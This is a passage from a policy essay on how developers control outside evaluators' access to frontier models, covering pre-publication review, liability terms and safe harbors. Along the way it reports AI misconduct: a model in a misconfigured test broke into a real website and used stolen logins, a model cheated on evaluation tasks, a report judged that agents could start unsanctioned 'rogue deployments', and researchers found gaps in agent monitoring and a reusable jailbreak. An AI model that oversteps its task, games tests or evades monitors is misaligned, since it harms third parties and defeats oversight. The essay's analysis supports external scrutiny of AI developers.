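To illustrate the second premise, the author uses projections from the AI Futures model of how much AI will speed up software research:

| Date | Best internal model | Model 3 months behind | Model 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
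| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

A three-month lag would give insiders an advantage of about 1.4 to 1 in June 2028 and about 20 to 1 by May 2029. These numbers are very speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap, because outsiders often work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. The second premise requires only that the direction of the gap is right, but the urgency of the argument depends a good deal on its size.

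A commenter on the essay strengthens the third premise. Only one company can be in the lead, so most people who work on safety, including those at the other labs, will be outside it when the work matters most. Even inside the leading company, managers may restrict the best model to a small group.

Security is the most obvious objection. Each additional partner raises the risk of a leak or theft, and organizations with special access would attract hackers and spies. The same commenter replies that the risk need not rise much if there is about one outsider with access for every five employees. Companies will also want systems that are safe even if an employee turns against them, and the same protections would work for outsiders. This argument is fairly persuasive for a handful of organizations, but less so for the author's full list, which runs from evaluators to grantmakers and people working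 on brain uploading. The author accepts that three to five organizations might provide most of the value.

**Cost** matters because the chips that serve an outsider can't serve a customer or the lab's own research at the same time. The author expects prices to rise but thinks donors could cover them if labs charged no markup. So far Anthropic's prices have fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Mythos Preview, after the free credits, to $8 for Mythos 5.2. Staff time may be harder to buy. Some commenters thought labs would worry about other groups asking for the same treatment, while another pointed out that labs lose very little by saying no.

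Speed of access is a harder problem. A lab needs time to test a new model and build safeguards before outsiders can use it, and the author expects government involvement to add further delay. To give outsiders access at the same time as its own staff, a lab would have to either share the model before those checks are finished or make its staff wait too. A company racing its competitors will dislike waiting, though people who want AI development to slow down may see the delay as an advantage.

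A general release doesn't guarantee equal access either. The author expected safeguards to be a minor obstacle, but several commenters disagreed. One said that Fable's safeguards made it refuse a broad range of work on controlling AI systems. Another said that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had said publicly that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for an evaluation before release. However, the essay is mainly about using models for research other than testing, which access for testing doesn't necessarily permit.

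### Anthropic's release pause and evaluators inside labs

In November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, a decision its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay. Whatever its merits for safety, the pause widens the access gap if Anthropic's staff keep using models that outsiders can't buy. It also makes outsiders more dependent on the company's choice of partners.

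*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a partial remedy, which is to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. This is one of the essay's five principles for legislation, and Amodei first suggested it in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The evaluators would have access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The precedent Amodei cites is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

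Tests just before release can come too late, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The arrangement lets a few outsiders see much more than any of the research programs do, but their job is to check Anthropic, so it doesn't help academics with other questions get access to the model.

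Anthropic also chose these evaluators itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

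The objection is serious, but strict rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates, because many people with a good understanding of frontier models know the people who build them. Accenture is less likely to have this social problem but has a financial one, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

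Anthropic has proposed giving companies less choice over who evaluates their models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A new system would rate evaluators and assign them, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

### A staged release board

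The idea of taking this choice away from developers predates these proposals. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) recommended that outsiders audit commercial models during a staged release, and that a neutral third party, a "staged release board", decide who gets early access. They suggested federal auditors as an alternative.

They argue that a developer who picks the recipients invites accusations of favoritism and of manipulating public opinion about its product. A board could ensure that recipients come from a range of academic disciplines and parts of society, and could reassure auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The GPT-2 scheme partly supports this argument. OpenAI included social scientists, but the Brown students did not get access and could appeal only to OpenAI.

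A board would have its own problems. Unless the law backed it, a developer could refuse to hand over the model. If a recipient the board had chosen leaked the model, the developer would suffer much of the damage from a decision it hadn't made. The board would also have to recruit from the same small pool as the evaluators, so it might not be very neutral. It would have to work fast, too. Anthropic expanded Glasswing eight weeks after announcing it, and many academic grant committees take longer than that to read applications.

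A board with more limited powers might avoid some of these problems. It could set the criteria, reserve places for researchers without money or connections, and hear appeals, while the developer could still reject applicants for stated security reasons. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing's, though it did not say that this body should choose who gets the model.

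### Governments as gatekeepers

Governments have begun to make some of these choices. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how quickly this happened in the United States. In early June 2026, a White House executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models qualify.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to ensure compliance. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations after the government approved.

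The order came ten days after Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. It applied to foreign nationals regardless of their work or security, so a foreign researcher at an American university would have lost access even if Anthropic had vetted them thoroughly. Vetting a researcher once for many models saves little effort if a government can suddenly overrule the result for entire nationalities.

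The EU has taken a more open approach. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. RUSI contrasts these published legal powers with the classified American threshold, and asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. Companies' own tiers raise the same questions. The AI Office's power to appoint experts resembles the board that Bommasani and colleagues wanted, except that the experts work on the regulator's behalf and can't pursue their own questions.

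## Control over publication, liability and the end of access

Researchers who need a developer's permission to use a model can still think independently about it, but if their results are bad for the developer, it can often delay the paper, close their account and sue them for breach of contract.

Money is the more familiar threat to evaluators' independence, and they have found it easier to deal with. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes payments to outside testers, none of which depend on the results.

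Access is harder to replace. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test OpenAI's public models as an ordinary customer, but it could not test a withheld one.

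Some of the GPT-2 partners who supplied outside evidence also co-wrote OpenAI's defense of its decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, including Kreps and McCain, who ran the credibility study, and three Middlebury researchers. The report recommends avoiding conflicts of interest when companies share models in commercial contexts. That advice matters more now that developers sell the models that researchers study.

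### Pre-publication review

Pre-publication review gives a developer the right to read a researcher's paper before the researcher submits it, and sometimes to block it. One reason is that a paper may contain a working method for misuse, which nobody can take back once it is online.

Researchers can also reveal confidential details without noticing, for example by publishing a table of output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may carry one company's know-how to another.

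METR defends these reviews, although its own work is subject to them. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) argues that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details being disclosed further. OpenAI had let METR read the model's unedited written reasoning, and would probably have shared less if it had been unable to check the report.

The case against review is that the developer judges criticism of itself. It may have a launch planned, and its reviewers may work with the people who built the safeguard that failed. It is also easy to treat embarrassment as a security risk. Charnock and colleagues' discussion of security risks includes damage to a developer's reputation if worrying behavior becomes public.

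A developer's review of papers before publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is honest. Suppose ten equally good studies test a model and four find a serious fault. If the developer blocks two of those four, readers see a fault in two studies out of eight, or 25%, instead of four out of ten, or 40%. They cannot correct for this unless they know how many papers the developer blocked.

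### A paper showing that a safeguard fails

The GPT-2 agreement let OpenAI veto publication only on safety grounds, so OpenAI could not properly have blocked a paper that was merely unflattering or useful to a competitor. Such a veto could apply, however, if a partner found a prompt that defeats a withheld model's safeguards every time and wanted to publish it.

OpenAI could say that the paper would teach people to misuse the model. The partner could reply that people rely on the safeguard and need to know that it doesn't work. Both are arguments about safety, so the limit on OpenAI's veto does not settle the dispute.

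The two sides could often agree by separating the finding from the method. A statement that the safeguard failed on all 50 test requests is very useful to the public but of little use to an attacker. The prompt that got past the safeguard is more useful to an attacker.

In a recent example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and found a single attack that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the attack in general terms: the institute built a program that inserted a reusable pattern into the conversation and kept it there from one turn to the next. The post does not print the pattern.

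In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Evidently, developers sometimes let outsiders announce that a safeguard has failed, but a government institute and a well-known evaluator have more leverage than a doctoral student would.

The separation also has drawbacks. Referees can't check an attack they haven't seen, and a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct it from a hint. But few people can use a published attack on a withheld model unless the weights leak or the attack also works on other models. If the developer plans to release the model soon, the public has more reason to hear about the failure and the developer has more reason to fix it first.

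It therefore seems reasonable for the developer to delay publication while it repairs the safeguard, but not to refuse indefinitely, because it could then leave the fault unrepaired and cite it as the reason to keep the paper secret.

Under the GPT-2 terms, OpenAI decided whether a partner could publish a paper. OpenAI's published summary of the terms mentions no appeal, no duty to give reasons and no deadline for a reply. Because approval had to be in writing, OpenAI could have stopped a paper by not answering. A partner could perhaps have gone to court and argued that the refusal had nothing to do with safety, but few academics would do that for one paper. A staged release board could hear such disputes more cheaply than a court.

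The usage terms also required partners to get OpenAI's permission to publish "derivative works", which would presumably include a fine-tuned version of GPT-2. The summary does not limit OpenAI to safety grounds for refusing permission here, so a partner might have been free to publish a result but not the altered model that other researchers needed to check it.

### Two periods of 30 days

Partners had to send OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and either side could end the agreement on 30 days' notice. OpenAI could therefore have given notice on the day it received a manuscript and ended access on the first day the partner was allowed to submit it.

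| Day | The paper | The model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner sends OpenAI the manuscript | OpenAI gives notice |
| 30 | The partner may submit, if OpenAI has approved | Access ends |
| 120 | Referees ask for another experiment | The partner can no longer run it |

The last row assumes that refereeing takes three months. The example follows from the terms, but there is no sign that OpenAI treated any GPT-2 partner this way. Referees would run into the same problem if a developer, without any bad motive, routinely closed partnerships once the partners had written up their results.

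The progress updates that partners owed every four weeks could prompt OpenAI to end access sooner. Suppose a partner reports a worrying result in an update and needs 60 more days to finish the analysis and write the paper. If OpenAI gives notice that day, access ends halfway through the remaining work and 60 days before the earliest possible submission. A partner who expected this would have a reason to write bland updates, and OpenAI would learn less from them.

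Both sides had the same right to end the agreement, but the partner had more to lose. OpenAI would have lost some feedback, while the partner could have lost its study. In 2019 the loss would have been temporary, because anyone could download the full GPT-2 from November onward. If a developer never releases its model, a partner that loses access may never be able to answer referees' questions about the study.

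Developers need some way to end access. Hurel and colleagues list time limits among the basic security principles for outside evaluations, and a fixed end date would meet that need. A right to end the agreement at any time on a month's notice does little for security, because a month is far too long in an emergency. The GPT-2 terms gave the partner 30 days to remedy even a serious breach.

### Unlimited liability

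Besides capping only its own liability, OpenAI gave its partners no warranties about GPT-2, except that it had the rights to the model.

The contract did not cap a university's liability, but OpenAI would still have needed a valid legal claim, for example that the university had broken the agreement and caused a loss.

To take invented figures, suppose a thief copies the weights from a badly protected university server, and a court puts the developer's loss at $5 million. The university owes the full $5 million, although it received the model for free and the project's budget was perhaps $100,000. If a mistake by the developer ruins the project instead, the university can recover no more than the cap on the developer's liability.

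The danger was probably modest for GPT-2, since a comparable model was fairly cheap to train. The same term would be much riskier in a contract for the weights of a model like Claude Mythos.

A liability clause would affect signatories differently. A large university might hesitate to sign because it has substantial assets to lose in a lawsuit. A small nonprofit might sign more readily because it could never pay a huge claim, but then the developer gets little protection. A researcher who signed personally could lose their savings.

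Liability also strengthens the publication veto. A partner that is fairly sure a refusal has nothing to do with safety could publish anyway, but if a court disagreed, it would be in breach of contract with no limit on damages. Most universities would give way long before a court ruled.

Remote access removes the risk that a partner will lose the weights, but partners can still cause harm with a model that acts on its own. OpenAI (2026) describes an accident at Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access. But someone had misconfigured the test, and the target's made-up name matched a real web address. A model broke into the real website and used login details it found there.

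OpenAI's account does not settle who should compensate the website's owner. The owner had signed nothing, so a contract between OpenAI and Irregular could only divide the cost between them. Irregular made the configuration error, but OpenAI supplied the model with weaker safeguards than the public gets. It seems unfair to make the evaluator bear all the risk in a case like this, especially if the developer asked for the test.

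Attacks by outsiders may also cost partners money. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with uncapped liability might not survive a more successful attack.

### What developers can block now

OpenAI's rules for research on its public models have been much looser. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, written in the GPT-3 period, OpenAI welcomes research papers about the API and does not require approval for them. It asks researchers to report security problems immediately and reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse. The policy does not specify these actions. They could include fixing the fault, which would be harmless, or closing the author's account, which could end the research.

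The rules for unreleased models are stricter, and as written, they are also stricter than the 2019 rules. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers may publish noncommercial research if they reveal no confidential information and OpenAI approves the paper in writing. The excerpts do not limit OpenAI to safety grounds for refusing approval. According to the accompanying post, OpenAI reviews papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts is useful, but it gives the developer a say in how a tester describes a disputed result.

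The definition of confidential information is very broad and includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, as well as the tester's own work based on that model. Evaluators often need earlier versions of a model or versions without safeguards. Because "versions and snapshots" also count as models, results from these versions may stay confidential even after OpenAI releases the finished product.

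In one excerpt, the confidentiality duty ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long time in AI, and a developer could call much of what it knows about a model a trade secret. The contract terms are also confidential, so until OpenAI published the excerpts, a tester might have struggled to tell readers what it had agreed to.

METR's reports partly show how OpenAI uses these powers. In November 2025, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The evaluation also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not checked, including that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. OpenAI could therefore influence both the evidence used in the report and its final text.

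The same approval requirement applied to METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

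OpenAI did allow METR to publish some unflattering results. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's main measurement is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The cheating made this figure almost meaningless, since it came to about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

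That is decent evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to launch.

Readers can judge a review better if they know what it removed. METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the cuts from METR's GPT-5 evaluation in an online comment: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions, but the missing reasoning extracts make it harder for readers to check METR's interpretation.

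METR also restricts information internally. Under its policy, only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). This lowers the chance of a leak but leaves fewer colleagues who can catch a mistake.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

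Companies had no veto over the report's text, but each could redact its own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. A company that disliked its results could also keep them out of the report by leaving silently before it approved any of its information for release. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

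METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided prompting comparisons between companies. Many careful authors would cut weak claims anyway, but an evaluator that depends on companies for future access has an extra reason to judge an unflattering claim too weak to include.

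Anthropic has used a different method, in which it writes a risk report and METR reviews it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A dependent reviewer can therefore disagree with its host in public, at least about the quality of an argument.

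### Safe harbors and outside standards

A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbor, which would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Account protection matters because testing a safeguard often looks just like trying to misuse the model.

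Some companies already had partial versions in 2024, mostly for conventional security research. OpenAI's also covered academic research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which again lets developers rule on the conduct of people who criticize them.

A safe harbor does less for people who study withheld models. A promise not to close accounts does not help researchers who never had one. Researchers with access will usually have signed a confidentiality agreement, which a general promise about good-faith testing may not override. The developer could also keep its promise but not invite the researcher to test the next model.

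Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluators are testing. They expect shared standards to shorten negotiations over terms. An evaluator could cite the standard instead of arguing for access from scratch, but even with good access, a report is not independent if the developer can still block its publication.

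Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their testing or published findings, provided that the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing user data. A developer's disclosure procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would seriously increase the risk. The promise is close to a safe harbor, and the Code is clearer about publication than the GPT-2 agreement was. However, the promise is part of the Code's rules for monitoring models already on the market, so evaluators who test an unreleased model still depend mainly on their contract.
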